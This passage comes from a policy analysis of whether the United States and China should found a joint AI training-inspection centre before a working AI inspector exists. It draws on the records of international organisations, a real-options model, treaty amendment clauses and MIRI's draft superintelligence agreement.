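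The organisations that ceased to exist had lasted 23 years on average, and 22% of them ended within ten years of founding. The risk was highest in the first three decades and levelled off after that. Technical and scientific organisations were the least likely to disappear, while security organisations tended to be dissolved or abandoned when the political situation behind them changed. Of the 47 organisations that existed on the eve of the First World War, 19 were technical and 2 dealt with security. Seventeen of the technical organisations survived the war, but neither of the security organisations did.

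That is a warning for the joint centre, which would do technical work for a security purpose. But an organisation that closes has not always failed. Successors replaced 61 of the 218, and 40 more merged with other organisations or became part of them, so in nearly half of the cases another organisation took over at least some of the work. These figures do not support a strong fear that weak bodies crowd out better ones, although they don't measure how long a weak body delayed its replacement.

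Gray's figure of 38% for zombie organisations comes from a narrower sample of 70 economic organisations between 1948 and 2013, all of which aimed at free trade among their members. She treated an organisation as dead in any year when the *Yearbook of International Organizations* omitted it or listed it as inactive. For the rest, she predicted members' trade from their wealth, distance, language and colonial history, and classed an organisation as a zombie if its members met but traded less than predicted.

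That measure is clever but rough. The prediction is an average, so some groups of countries will fall below it even if their organisations work well, and trade depends on much that no secretariat controls. An organisation may also do useful work outside trade. The Economic Community of West African States achieved little on trade but developed what Gray reports is widely regarded as Africa's most effective peacekeeping system. The 38% is therefore a reasonable caution about trade organisations, but it is a poor guide to how an inspectorate would perform.

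Her explanation may apply to AI coordination bodies better than her percentages do. She argues that organisations stay active when they can attract good staff and let them make decisions, and her tests support this. The Caribbean trade body CARICOM struggled to fill senior posts in Georgetown, Guyana, as the city grew poorer and more dangerous. A body without tools has a similar difficulty, because capable engineers will not stay long in a job with nothing to build or inspect.

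In a later policy brief, *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, Gray (2026) judges quiet organisations more favourably. She writes that stagnation can be "politically useful dormancy", since a body with a small staff keeps its legal authority and its knowledge at low cost until governments want it again. Her example is the organisation that Washington created in 1948 to coordinate Marshall Plan aid in Europe. It lost its purpose as the aid ended, but its members kept meeting and in 1961 turned it into the OECD. The IAEA's early years fit this pattern too. However, nobody can tell in advance whether a dormant organisation will become active again.

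### Scores for the four bodies, and the failures that are missing

The scores in this table are judgements, and a reader who weighed the evidence differently could move several of them up or down a step.

| Body | Lock-in | Capture | Hollow body | Crowding out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seabed Authority | High at first: governments rewrote the 1982 terms in 1994 | Medium: disputed accusations about the secretariat, but no mine approved | Medium: it oversees exploration but has no mining rules | Low: the United States has opened a rival route |
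| CTBTO | High for the 44 ratifications, medium for the station list | Low | Low for monitoring, high for inspections | Low: no sign that it has blocked a better system |
| IAEA | Medium: the 1971 limits lasted until the 1990s | Medium: it promotes nuclear energy as well as policing it | Medium until 1970, low since | Low: it made the Non-Proliferation Treaty easier to enforce |
| Intelsat | Low: the interim terms had a deadline | High at first: Comsat held a majority and ran the system | Low | Medium: members had to consult it before starting rivals |

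All four bodies lasted for decades, but the table can't show how often early bodies fail, because the four were not chosen at random. By Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's count, about 61% of organisations survived, so four chosen at random would all be survivors only about 14% of the time. People still write about these four because they lasted and became important. She criticises scholars on the same grounds for explaining NATO's long life without studying alliances that dissolved.

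The table leaves out the European Launcher Development Organisation, one of the defunct organisations in her data. Several European countries and Australia set it up in the early 1960s to build a satellite rocket, which none of them yet had. They fixed the division of work by country, with Britain building the first stage, France the second and West Germany the third. No launch put a satellite into orbit, and the members abandoned the rocket in 1973. Two years later the organisation merged with its scientific counterpart to form the European Space Agency, which built the successful Ariane rocket. Including it would add a costly case of lock-in to the table, but one that did not prevent a better body from following.

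Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's count also omits bodies that never opened, such as the International Trade Organization, which Congress refused to approve. The bias may also work in the other direction. Long-lived organisations have had more time to accumulate scandals and outdated rules, and researchers study them more, so their faults are easier to list than those of a small body that did its job and closed.

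A fairer test would compare the fates of all the organisations that governments founded before the technology or treaty was ready with the fates of those founded afterwards. Neither scholar recorded which organisations belonged to which group. The joint centre would not appear in either data set, because both leave out organisations with only two members.

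## When does building early beat waiting?

Nobody has compared enough early and late bodies to say which do better, so founders have to reason about when to build. Writers on technology policy have explained why it is hard to act well either early or late, and economists have a method for estimating the value of waiting.

### Too little knowledge, then too little control

In 1980, David Collingridge, a British scholar who studied how societies control technology, described what scholars call the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can still change its course, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, change has become slow and expensive.

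The joint centre would face the dilemma twice, because it would use one new technology, the AI inspector, to control another, the training of large models. If the two governments waited for a good inspector, they would know which records and sites it needed, but by then developers would have built data centres not designed for inspection, and investors would be counting on ever larger training runs. If the governments acted now, they could still ask developers to build for inspection, but they wouldn't know which records and sites the inspector would need.

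Environmental lawyer Edward Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks* (2016) agrees that the dilemma is real but finds it less disabling in practice. Parson treats knowledge and control as separate conditions and argues that either can make up for weakness in the other. Nuclear regulators could not reliably calculate the chance of a rare disaster, but they could insist on several layers of protection because they had few plants to oversee, competent operators and hardly any political opposition to strict safety rules. AI is among his hardest cases because people use one name for many different capabilities, so a rule can easily cover too much or too little.

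The joint centre's task is narrower than controlling AI in general. A large training run needs many chips and a lot of electricity, and few data centres can host one, so inspectors would have physical quantities to measure and few sites to visit. But the centre would lack the broad support for strict rules that nuclear regulators enjoyed.

When waiting risks serious harm, Parson recommends adopting controls before anyone knows exactly which ones are needed, provided regulators can later tighten, loosen or redirect them. He would give technical bodies more authority to do this, but admits this raises accountability problems.

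*Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) argues that people who cite the dilemma often neglect Collingridge's own remedies. He advised keeping several options open, preferring small units to large ones, and choosing options with low fixed costs when nobody knows how expensive a mistake would be to correct. He also thought that learning by trial and error requires interest groups that share power, each with a veto. The Open Skies Treaty and the WTO give reason to doubt this last point, since vetoes there kept members from correcting rules that had stopped working. Vetoes can still prevent large mistakes when they apply to new commitments.

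### What it is worth to wait

Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, explains the value of waiting with an imaginary factory that makes one widget a year forever. The factory costs $800, which the owner can never get back. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to either $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. The interest rate is 10%.

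If the firm builds now, its expected sales are worth $1,100 in today's money, so it gains $300. Under the rule usually taught in business schools, it should therefore build. But waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386 today. By waiting, the firm loses a year's sales but avoids owning a factory that loses money. The $86 difference is the value of being able to decide later.

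*The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1986) found that under reasonable assumptions a firm should wait until a project's benefits are twice its costs. *Investment under Uncertainty* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1994) developed the approach at book length.

The argument for waiting depends on two conditions: the firm can't recover its money once it invests, and it can still invest later. If Pindyck's firm had to build now or never, it should build now. It should also build now if the factory cost less than about $642, because the sales lost by waiting would then outweigh the protection that waiting gives.

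Much of this supports the critics of building early. A body is hard to undo and its tool is uncertain, so governments should want benefits well above the cost before they commit. But the widget price will change whether or not the firm builds, so the firm can learn by waiting. Governments that wait will learn little about an inspector if nobody pays to develop one, and the market probably won't.

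The firm also owns its chance to invest, which Pindyck says comes from patents, land, or know-how and reputation built up over time. Two governments that have done no preparatory work may not have a comparable opportunity, since each needs the other's consent, and one may have lost interest by the time the inspector is ready.

### A model of the choice

The model below is this reference's own illustration, and its numbers are assumptions, not estimates. A body either works or fails. One that works with a design suited to the finished tool has a value of 1. The choice then depends on four numbers:

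- q is the chance that a body begun only after the tool exists is ready in time.
- s is the chance that an early body works.
- v is the share of the full value that a working early body delivers with its older design.
- b is the share of late chances that a failed early body blocks. If b is 0.5, a failure halves the chance of a later success.

Waiting is worth q. Building early is worth

sv + (1 − s)q(1 − b).

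The first part covers the case in which the early body works. The second covers the case in which it fails and the governments try again, with a chance that the failure has reduced. Building early is worth more than waiting when

s > qb / (v − q(1 − b)),

provided that the denominator is positive. If it is zero or negative, even a working early body is worth no more than the second attempt after a failure, and waiting wins.

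If q = 0.3, v = 0.6 and b = 0.5, waiting is worth 0.30. An early body with a 50% chance of working is worth 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.15, or 0.375, so the governments should build. An early body with only a 20% chance of working is worth 0.24, so they should wait. The break-even chance is 33%. The table gives the break-even chance for other values, with b held at 0.5.

| Chance that a late body is ready in time (q) | s must exceed, if the early design keeps its full value (v = 1) | s must exceed, if it keeps 60% (v = 0.6) |
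|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | 0.67 | No chance is high enough |

In the bottom right-hand case, even an early body that was certain to work would be worth 0.6, while waiting is worth 0.8. Building early can beat waiting only if v, the share of its value that the older design would keep, is greater than q, the chance that a late body arrives in time. Founders can begin by comparing the two.

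When v exceeds q, the more late chances an early body's failure would block, the likelier it must be to work for building early to beat waiting. With q = 0.3 and v = 0.6, it needs a 17% chance of working if its failure would block a fifth of late chances, and a 44% chance if it would block four-fifths.

### What the model leaves out

An early body costs money for years before its tool exists. If those extra costs equal 5% of the full value, the break-even chance in the worked example rises from 0.33 to 0.44.

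Members may also upgrade a body that works. Suppose q is 0.5 and an early body starts at 60% of full value, with an even chance of a complete and timely upgrade. Its v averages 0.8, and the break-even chance falls from 0.71 to 0.45.

A failed body can also teach lessons that help the next attempt. The European rocket organisation that never put a satellite into orbit was replaced by one that did. If the lessons help the next attempt more than the embarrassment hurts it, b falls below zero. However, a failed body has zero value in the model, and a compliance inspector that gave false assurance could be worse than having none.

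The most serious omission is that an early body's chance of success is linked to a late one's. Cihon and colleagues warn that the underlying problem in AI governance may be geopolitical, in which case a new structure would solve the wrong problem. Hostility between the United States and China would then make an early body fail as well as a late one.

Suppose that relations are equally likely to turn out well or badly. If they go well, an early body has an 80% chance of working and a late one has a 60% chance of being ready. If they go badly, neither has any chance. On average, s is 0.4 and q is 0.3. With v at 0.6 and b at 0.5, the formula gives 0.33 for building early and 0.30 for waiting. But calculating the good and bad cases separately and then averaging them gives 0.27 for building early and 0.30 for waiting. Waiting is better because the early body succeeds only when relations go well,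 and a late one would probably have succeeded then too, with a better design.

### Where supporters and critics put the numbers

The slowness of treaty negotiations suggests a low q. Cihon and colleagues add, however, that international law has sometimes responded quickly to new technology, and that small, informal groups of like-minded governments may move faster. The value of q also depends on the tool. It is high for AI facilitation, which hardly needs a body, and much lower for monitoring between rivals. Forethought also expects diplomats to adopt AI coordination tools more slowly than businesses do.

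Survival rates are a poor guide to s, because many organisations survive without doing their job. A better guide is whether anyone had tested the body's main method. Seismologists had run international trials before governments built the test-ban network, but the seabed negotiators wrote terms for an industry that did not exist. Nobody has yet shown that an AI inspector can catch a government that is trying to cheat, so s is probably low for a joint centre founded now around such a tool, though each successful trial would raise it.

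The value of an old design, v, varies widely. Film cameras gave Open Skies members much the same pictures as digital ones would have, so v was high. Utah's digital signature law was worth very little once customers had chosen another way to pay. Fast progress in AI lowers v for any rule written around a particular system.

The evidence on blocking is the weakest. A b close to 1 looks too pessimistic in general, because so many defunct organisations had successors. But a two-member centre would be harder to replace than most, since the same two governments would have to try again after falling out.

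Supporters and critics may disagree less about q than about the other figures, since both expect a central body to be slow to set up. Suppose both accept a q of 0.3. For a supporter who thinks a careful design would keep 90% of its value and a failure would block only 20% of late chances, building early beats waiting if the early body has at least a 9% chance of working. For a critic who puts those figures at 40% and 80%, it needs at least a 71% chance. These positions are hypothetical, but they show that the argument depends mainly on how well an early design ages and how much damage a failure does.

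A critic could instead argue that q is high, but would need some reason to think that governments would found an inspectorate faster than they usually conclude treaties. The most plausible reason is that governments would be persuaded sooner by watching an inspector work than by being promised one. Seeing an inspector at work would do less to settle how much access to grant, because that depends as much on secrecy as on technical confidence.

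### Building only the parts that do not depend on the tool

As a middle course, the governments could agree on a definition of an incident, train inspectors, start work on legal recognition and pay for trials, but leave access rights and technical specifications until they have a tool.

Forethought proposes this kind of groundwork for confidential monitoring, so that people can adopt the technology as soon as it is viable. It suggests building a system to tell real environments from counterfeit ones and measuring how often it succeeds. Engineers could also look for ways to prove to two parties exactly what code is running on a computer in the room with them. For checking public institutions, Forethought suggests testing software on well-understood historical cases whose internal documents are now public, such as the emails of the collapsed energy company Enron. The United States and China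 could similarly test inspectors on the records of old training runs, with violations planted in some of them.

In the model, groundwork raises q and leaves v at 1, because the founders write the design once they know the tool. Suppose it raises q from 0.3 to 0.45. With v at 0.6 for a complete early body and b at 0.5, that body would need a 67% chance of working to beat groundwork, up from 33% to beat waiting alone. If groundwork raised q only to 0.32, the required chance would barely change.

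Groundwork can also do harm, since a hotline and a small staff could become an excuse for inaction as easily as a centre without working tools. Some parts that don't depend on the tool, such as the voting rule, are also the hardest to change. Under Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, founders could settle a list of emergency contacts at once but would need to be much more careful about a mutual veto.

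The parts may also be hard to negotiate separately. Washington might refuse to commit money for ten years without knowing whether Beijing will open its data centres, and Beijing might refuse to discuss access until it has equal votes. Negotiators often settle such issues together, because each side gives up something on one to gain something on another.

Building the whole body early is still better when the opportunity will not return. For a few months after a serious AI incident, the two governments might accept inspections that neither would have considered a year earlier. Trained staff and tested software would help them use that opportunity, but they would have to sign the access rights during those months, with whatever inspector they had.

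## Which design choices reduce the risks?

Governments that sign an agreement in a hurry can still include terms that let them correct mistakes later. Treaty lawyers have standard clauses for this, and political scientists have studied when governments use them. Many of these clauses reduce one risk by increasing another, so founders need to know the drawbacks of each.

### When governments choose flexible terms

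In *Rational Design*, Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001) treated the features of international agreements as deliberate solutions to the problems their members face. They used game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice, to predict which features governments would choose. Eight case studies tested some of these predictions in areas such as trade, aviation, pollution and prisoners of war.

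The theory predicts that governments will want more flexible terms when they are less certain how circumstances will change, and all five studies that tested this supported it. It also predicts that they will want more flexibility when they disagree sharply over who gains what, which three of four studies supported. They should want less flexibility when there are many members, because each adjustment then takes longer to negotiate, and the only study that examined this supported it. The joint centre would have an untried inspector and just two members, so the theory predicts very flexible terms.

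The project also predicted that uncertain governments would insist on more individual control, such as a veto, to protect themselves from surprises. Both studies that tested this prediction supported it. Uncertainty would therefore probably lead the centre's founders to ask both for rules that are easy to change and for the power to block any change.

These findings describe what governments choose, so they don't show that flexible bodies work better. In a critical response, Alexander Wendt objected that the theory treats uncertainty as if governments knew every possible outcome and its odds. Koremenos and colleagues accepted the point, which matters for AI because nobody can list everything an inspector might do in ten years. Two contributors, Ronald Mitchell and Patricia Keilbach, added that governments prefer rigid terms when each side's benefit depends on the other doing exactly what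 was agreed. A mutual limit on training is that kind of bargain, so flexibility suits the methods of checking the limit better than the promise to respect it.

Koremenos later studied a larger, random sample of agreements from four fields and found that governments set an end date more often when uncertainty and risk aversion are high, and less often when an end date is costly. In *The Continent of International Law*, she reports that the typical agreement in a random sample has an end date, as do more than 80% of economic agreements and just over half of environmental ones. According to *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014), agreements without an end date took twice as long to negotiate, perhaps because governments bargain harder over terms that will bind them for longer. However, easy subjects might lead to both quick talks and end dates, so end dates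 may not explain the whole difference.

Laurens, Hollway and Morin (2023), in *Checking for Updates*, examined how often members formally updated 371 environmental treaties. Members updated a treaty more often if it had more developed institutions, and also if its drafters had included features that anticipated change. They had updated a 1979 treaty on migratory animals eleven times, but had never updated a 1977 ban on hostile modification of the environment, although the techniques had advanced. This gives some support to building early, because a working body brings its members new information. But negotiators may create stronger institutions for subjects they already expect to change, and the study did not assess whether the updates improved anything.

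### Rules that members can change

Rules that don't specify a tool reduce lock-in, but they shift disputes from the treaty's terms to the test of whether a tool complies, as the Open Skies members found with their 30-centimetre resolution limit. Founders therefore need to decide who runs the test and who settles disagreements about the result.

Founders can also put details that will become outdated into a technical annex, which members can change more easily than the treaty itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a single negative vote defeats an amendment to the main text. A technical change to the annexes takes effect if the executive council recommends it and no member objects within 90 days. If a member does object, the members can still adopt the change by a two-thirds vote. In 2019 they added the Novichok family of nerve agents to the treaty's lists, twenty months after attackers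 used one in Salisbury, England.

In *Treaty amendment procedures*, Bélanger and Morin surveyed 491 amendment procedures in 691 environmental treaties and found that these treaties were also becoming easier to adapt, generally with some added flexibility. One common form lets a member that dislikes a change keep its old obligations. That wouldn't work at the joint centre, because neither government would accept a stricter limit that bound only itself. A two-thirds vote is also impossible with two members, so a lighter procedure there would need an outsider to break ties.

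Making annexes easier to amend also gives more power to the people who draft them. Members usually vote on what the technical staff propose, and few governments have enough experts to check it. A director who favoured one supplier could write that supplier's record format into an annex as a routine update. Founders can reduce this risk by requiring each proposal to be published with its reasons and letting either government call for an outside review, although each review slows the procedure.

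The UN Secretary-General's mechanism for investigating alleged use of chemical and biological weapons shows how such discretion can become a grievance. Any UN member can ask for an investigation, and the Secretary-General can open one without a vote in the Security Council. The mechanism has no permanent inspectorate, so the Secretary-General calls on experts and laboratories from a roster nominated by governments. Experts drew up the procedures in 1989, the General Assembly endorsed them in 1990, and experts revised the technical appendices in 2007.

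In October 2026 Russia and 17 other countries, including China and Iran, asked the UN Secretary-General to review the procedures for chemical weapons investigations, saying that the core principles had not been updated since 1990, according to Sputnik's *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, so this is the complainants' version of the history. Technical updates would not satisfy governments that object to who controls an investigation. But reopening the core text would give them a chance to weaken the Secretary-General's power to start one.

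The mechanism's record in Syria supports keeping that power. In March 2013 the Syrian government asked for an investigation, and the Secretary-General agreed within days. Talks over access lasted until August. The inspectors had just reached Damascus when rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin struck the suburb of Ghouta. Within a month, the inspectors confirmed that sarin had been used. The procedures let the UN assemble a team quickly, but access depended on the government in control of the sites.

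Sunset clauses limit lock-in by making members decide again, but each decision gives opponents a chance to shut the body down. The support unit of the Biological Weapons Convention has survived its renewals partly because it threatens nobody. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's drafters chose a safer design, with a first term of 25 years, after which a majority of members would decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. Members could not choose to end it at once, and no single government could block the decision.

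Members extended the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely in 1995, so countries without nuclear weapons lost a regular opportunity to press the nuclear powers to disarm. Two governments can't extend an agreement by majority vote, but they could agree that its terms continue until both accept new ones. The government that benefits from the old terms would then have little reason to negotiate.

An interim arrangement avoids some of this trouble when the members who want change grow stronger before the deadline, as they did at Intelsat. But at the joint centre, the government that was ahead in AI at the start might still be ahead five years later. The founders can also set expiry dates for parts of the centre, such as an inspector's certificate, instead of for the whole centre.

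### Keeping the centre open when a member objects

Guaranteed staff and funding, such as several years' costs paid in advance, keep a body from existing in name only, but they also protect a body that deserves to lose its funding. If a company captured the body's staff, a government that objected could not cut their budget. An outside auditor with the power to suspend particular contracts would partly solve this problem.

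Default appointments prevent a member from emptying a tribunal as the United States emptied the WTO Appellate Body. The Iran–United States Claims Tribunal is the closest precedent for a body with two hostile members. The two governments agreed to create it in January 1981, when Iran released the American hostages. Each government appoints three of the tribunal's nine judges, and those six choose three more from other countries. If they can't agree, an outside appointing authority chooses them. Despite decades without diplomatic relations, neither government has been able to close the tribunal by leaving the neutral seats vacant.

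Iran accepted those terms when Washington had frozen billions of dollars in Iranian assets. The agreement put $1 billion of that money into an account for paying successful American claimants, and Iran promised to top it up whenever it fell below $500 million. In 2000 the tribunal found that Iran had broken this promise. The joint centre would have no frozen assets behind it, so its default rules would be easier to ignore. Washington and Beijing would also have to agree on an outsider. They might prefer to draw up a list of acceptable appointees at signing, before either had a stake in a particular case.

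A fallback clause keeps work going when the main procedure fails, as Article 25 did for some WTO members. But a comfortable fallback removes the pressure to repair the main procedure. Founders of an inspectorate must also consider which procedure a cheating government would prefer. If the fallback is human inspectors and they would find less than the AI inspector, that government would gain by refusing to renew the AI's certificate. The fallback should therefore give human inspectors enough extra access that blocking the AI gains nothing. Both governments would dislike that access, and some of their reasons would be good.

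### Testing the inspector and choosing who builds it

California's new rules bar auditors from jobs in which they have a conflict of interest. The joint centre could similarly exclude any supplier that trains large models or depends on a company that does. This would reduce the risk of capture, but it would also rule out many of the engineers best able to build an inspector. Buying inspectors from two unconnected suppliers and comparing their findings would help, unless both inspectors had learned the same mistakes from the same data.

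The governments could instead build the inspection tool together. From 2007 Britain and Norway jointly developed a device to confirm that a sealed container held weapons-grade plutonium. It showed only whether the container passed or failed, so an inspector learned nothing else about a weapon's design. Specialists from both countries could examine the equipment. But the two countries are allies, and their device checked a narrow physical property. An AI model is much harder to examine, and an engineer who helps build an inspection tool also learns how to deceive it.

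Trial runs reduce the risk of relying too heavily on a tool too soon. American and Soviet experience with limiting nuclear tests is a useful precedent. In 1974 the two governments agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, but they could not agree on how to measure the explosions. The Soviet Union preferred distant seismic readings, while the United States wanted to lower a cable into a hole near the bomb. The United States later accused the Soviet Union of probable violations.

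In August and September 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists measure one nuclear explosion at its own test site. The scientists used both seismic and hydrodynamic methods on the same blasts and compared the results. The governments signed detailed measurement rules in June 1990, and the Threshold Test Ban Treaty took effect that December. The experiment helped by giving negotiators common data, although warmer relations also helped. The two countries had agreed on a limit for the size of explosions before agreeing on how to measure them, which led to sixteen years of argument about compliance.

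A standby agreement needs a trigger that opponents can't easily block, and the nuclear test ban lacks one. The Secretary-General's mechanism needs only a request and a decision. For the joint centre, the trigger could be an inspector's success in a published trial, but whoever designed the trial could make it too hard or too easy. A government that feared inspection would want a trial that no inspector could pass, while one eager to certify its own companies might want an easy one.

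### The draft superintelligence agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that campaigns against building superhuman AI, has drafted a treaty that resembles the joint centre's agreement. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop the development of AI able to destroy humanity. The draft is useful because it turns general ideas into clauses with numbers, though many people reject the researchers' view of the danger.

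The draft measures training computation in floating-point operations (FLOP) and the size of a group of chips against Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip.

| Limit | Figure | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored training | Above 10^22 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Any training | Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
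| Groups of chips | Above the capacity of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025 | Owners must keep them in monitored facilities |

The training ban would cover models well below the present frontier. MIRI's *Summary* cites an estimate that by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP, which is ten times the proposed ceiling.

The draft gives control to an Executive Council, which decides by consensus and whose first members are the United States and China. A technical secretariat, the Coalition Technical Body, proposes changes to the computing limits, and either government can veto them. In an emergency, the secretariat's director-general can immediately change the computing limits, the permitted size of chip groups or the boundaries of banned research. Such changes expire after 30 days unless the council approves them. Amending the articles also requires the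 council's consensus. Other member countries can recommend amendments but not vote on them.

The consensus rule protects against pressure to relax the limits, as Scher and colleagues argue, but it can also stop members from tightening them. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by about two-thirds each year. If that continued for the three years between the treaty's review conferences, a training run at the 10^24 limit could produce a model as capable as one that now takes 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The draft's ban on much AI research should slow this trend, but Scher and colleagues do not assume that it would stop it. An emergency change lasts only 30 days, so a government that preferred the old limit could wait for the change to expire. The founders could instead let the stricter limit stand until both governments agreed to relax it, though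 the director-general would then have great power over their companies.

The director-general's appointment has a similar weakness. The council makes it by consensus for a four-year term, renewable once, and the draft does not say who takes over if the two governments can't agree. Challenge inspections of suspected sites also require the council's consensus, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. This provision is modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention but reverses the convention's default, under which an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority votes to stop it.

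Vetoes would do less damage to the draft agreement than to the joint centre, because the United States and China would each also run independent verification, and the secretariat would have to pass on everything it learned, unfiltered. This would give both countries a strong fallback, but it would give up the secrecy that the joint centre's three short answers would protect. The agreement has no end date, and a member can leave on a year's notice, during which it must surrender or disable its large groups of chips. A government that had decided to race ahead would probably refuse to do so. The draft allows other members to respond to dangerous AI projects with sanctions or, as a last resort, military force.

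The draft is more flexible about the inspection tools. It defines verification of chip use as any method that can tell permitted activity from prohibited activity, which leaves the later technology open. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips while engineers developed tamper-resistant mechanisms that would allow fewer visits.

An appendix describes one possible path in six stages. In the first, the two governments issue a joint declaration, track hardware and begin research on verification. In the second, they open secure channels, exchange confidential information each year and notify each other of large training runs. In the third, they negotiate limits and test ways to check how chips are being used. The full agreement comes only in the fourth. The last two stages cover the research needed to make superintelligence safe and, eventually, developing it.

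This sequence sensibly places tests before binding limits, but it doesn't specify what result would end one stage and begin the next. It is also offered as a hypothetical path, not a recommendation. MIRI expects that a crisis might suddenly create the political will for a treaty, but governments would also be most tempted to skip the tests during a crisis.

### What to settle for the joint centre

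The example specification below is for the imagined US–China centre. The centre would start with human inspectors, so it would have work to do even if no AI inspector ever passed its trial.

| Part | Settle at signing | Leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | One limit on training computation, with three possible findings for each site | Any further duties |
| Limit | A starting figure, and the procedure for revising it | Later figures |
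| Voting | Both governments approve new duties; an outsider fills any post vacant for 60 days from an agreed list | Whether other countries join |
| Staff and money | Human inspectors, lawyers and a small engineering team, with five years' costs paid in advance | The engineers' later specialities |
| Access | What human inspectors may see at a list of large data centres | What an AI inspector may read |
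| Technical specification | The results that an inspector must achieve | Record formats, hardware and suppliers |
| Standby agreement | Who judges the trial, and what follows a pass | The date of activation |
| Duration | Five years, then a choice between permanent terms and another fixed term; existing terms continue meanwhile | The permanent terms |

The governments should begin testing before they settle the AI inspector's access. For trials on old training records, an outside laboratory would choose the planted violations at random from lists supplied by both governments and keep them secret until the trial ended. A two-year parallel trial at a few live sites could follow.

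Small trials would be misleading. If the founders required an inspector to catch nine of ten planted violations, one that catches only 70% of such violations would still pass about 15% of the time, while one that catches 90% would fail about a quarter of the time. With 100 violations and a pass mark of 85, the weaker inspector would pass less than once in a thousand trials and the stronger one would fail about one time in 25. These odds assume that the violations are independent and resemble those a real cheat would attempt. No trial can guarantee that resemblance, so both governments should be able to add new kinds of violation each year.

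There should be a separate limit on false alarms. An inspector that checked 100 compliant data centres every month and wrongly accused 1% of them each time would make about 12 false accusations a year. Koremenos and colleagues describe the same difficulty in agreements on prisoners of war, where negotiators left some slack because retaliating for every apparent violation would start feuds. At the joint centre, human inspectors should check each "over the limit" finding before either government receives it. They would need to finish within days, since a prohibited training run could end before then.

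Once a software inspector passed its tests, the outside laboratory would certify it, and it would start work unless both governments objected. Either government could ask for one 90-day review but could not delay the start indefinitely. The certificate would expire after two years. If no successor had passed by then, human inspectors would resume work with the wider access that the governments had agreed to in advance. A government therefore could not stop inspections merely by withholding a signature, and it would gain less by rejecting every new version of the software.

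Inspectors' access would be the hardest part to settle. The US and China both accepted challenge inspections when they joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, but in 1998 Congress passed a law that lets the US president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. If Congress did the same for AI data centres, China would probably claim an equivalent right, and the centre's inspectors could be kept out of the most important sites.
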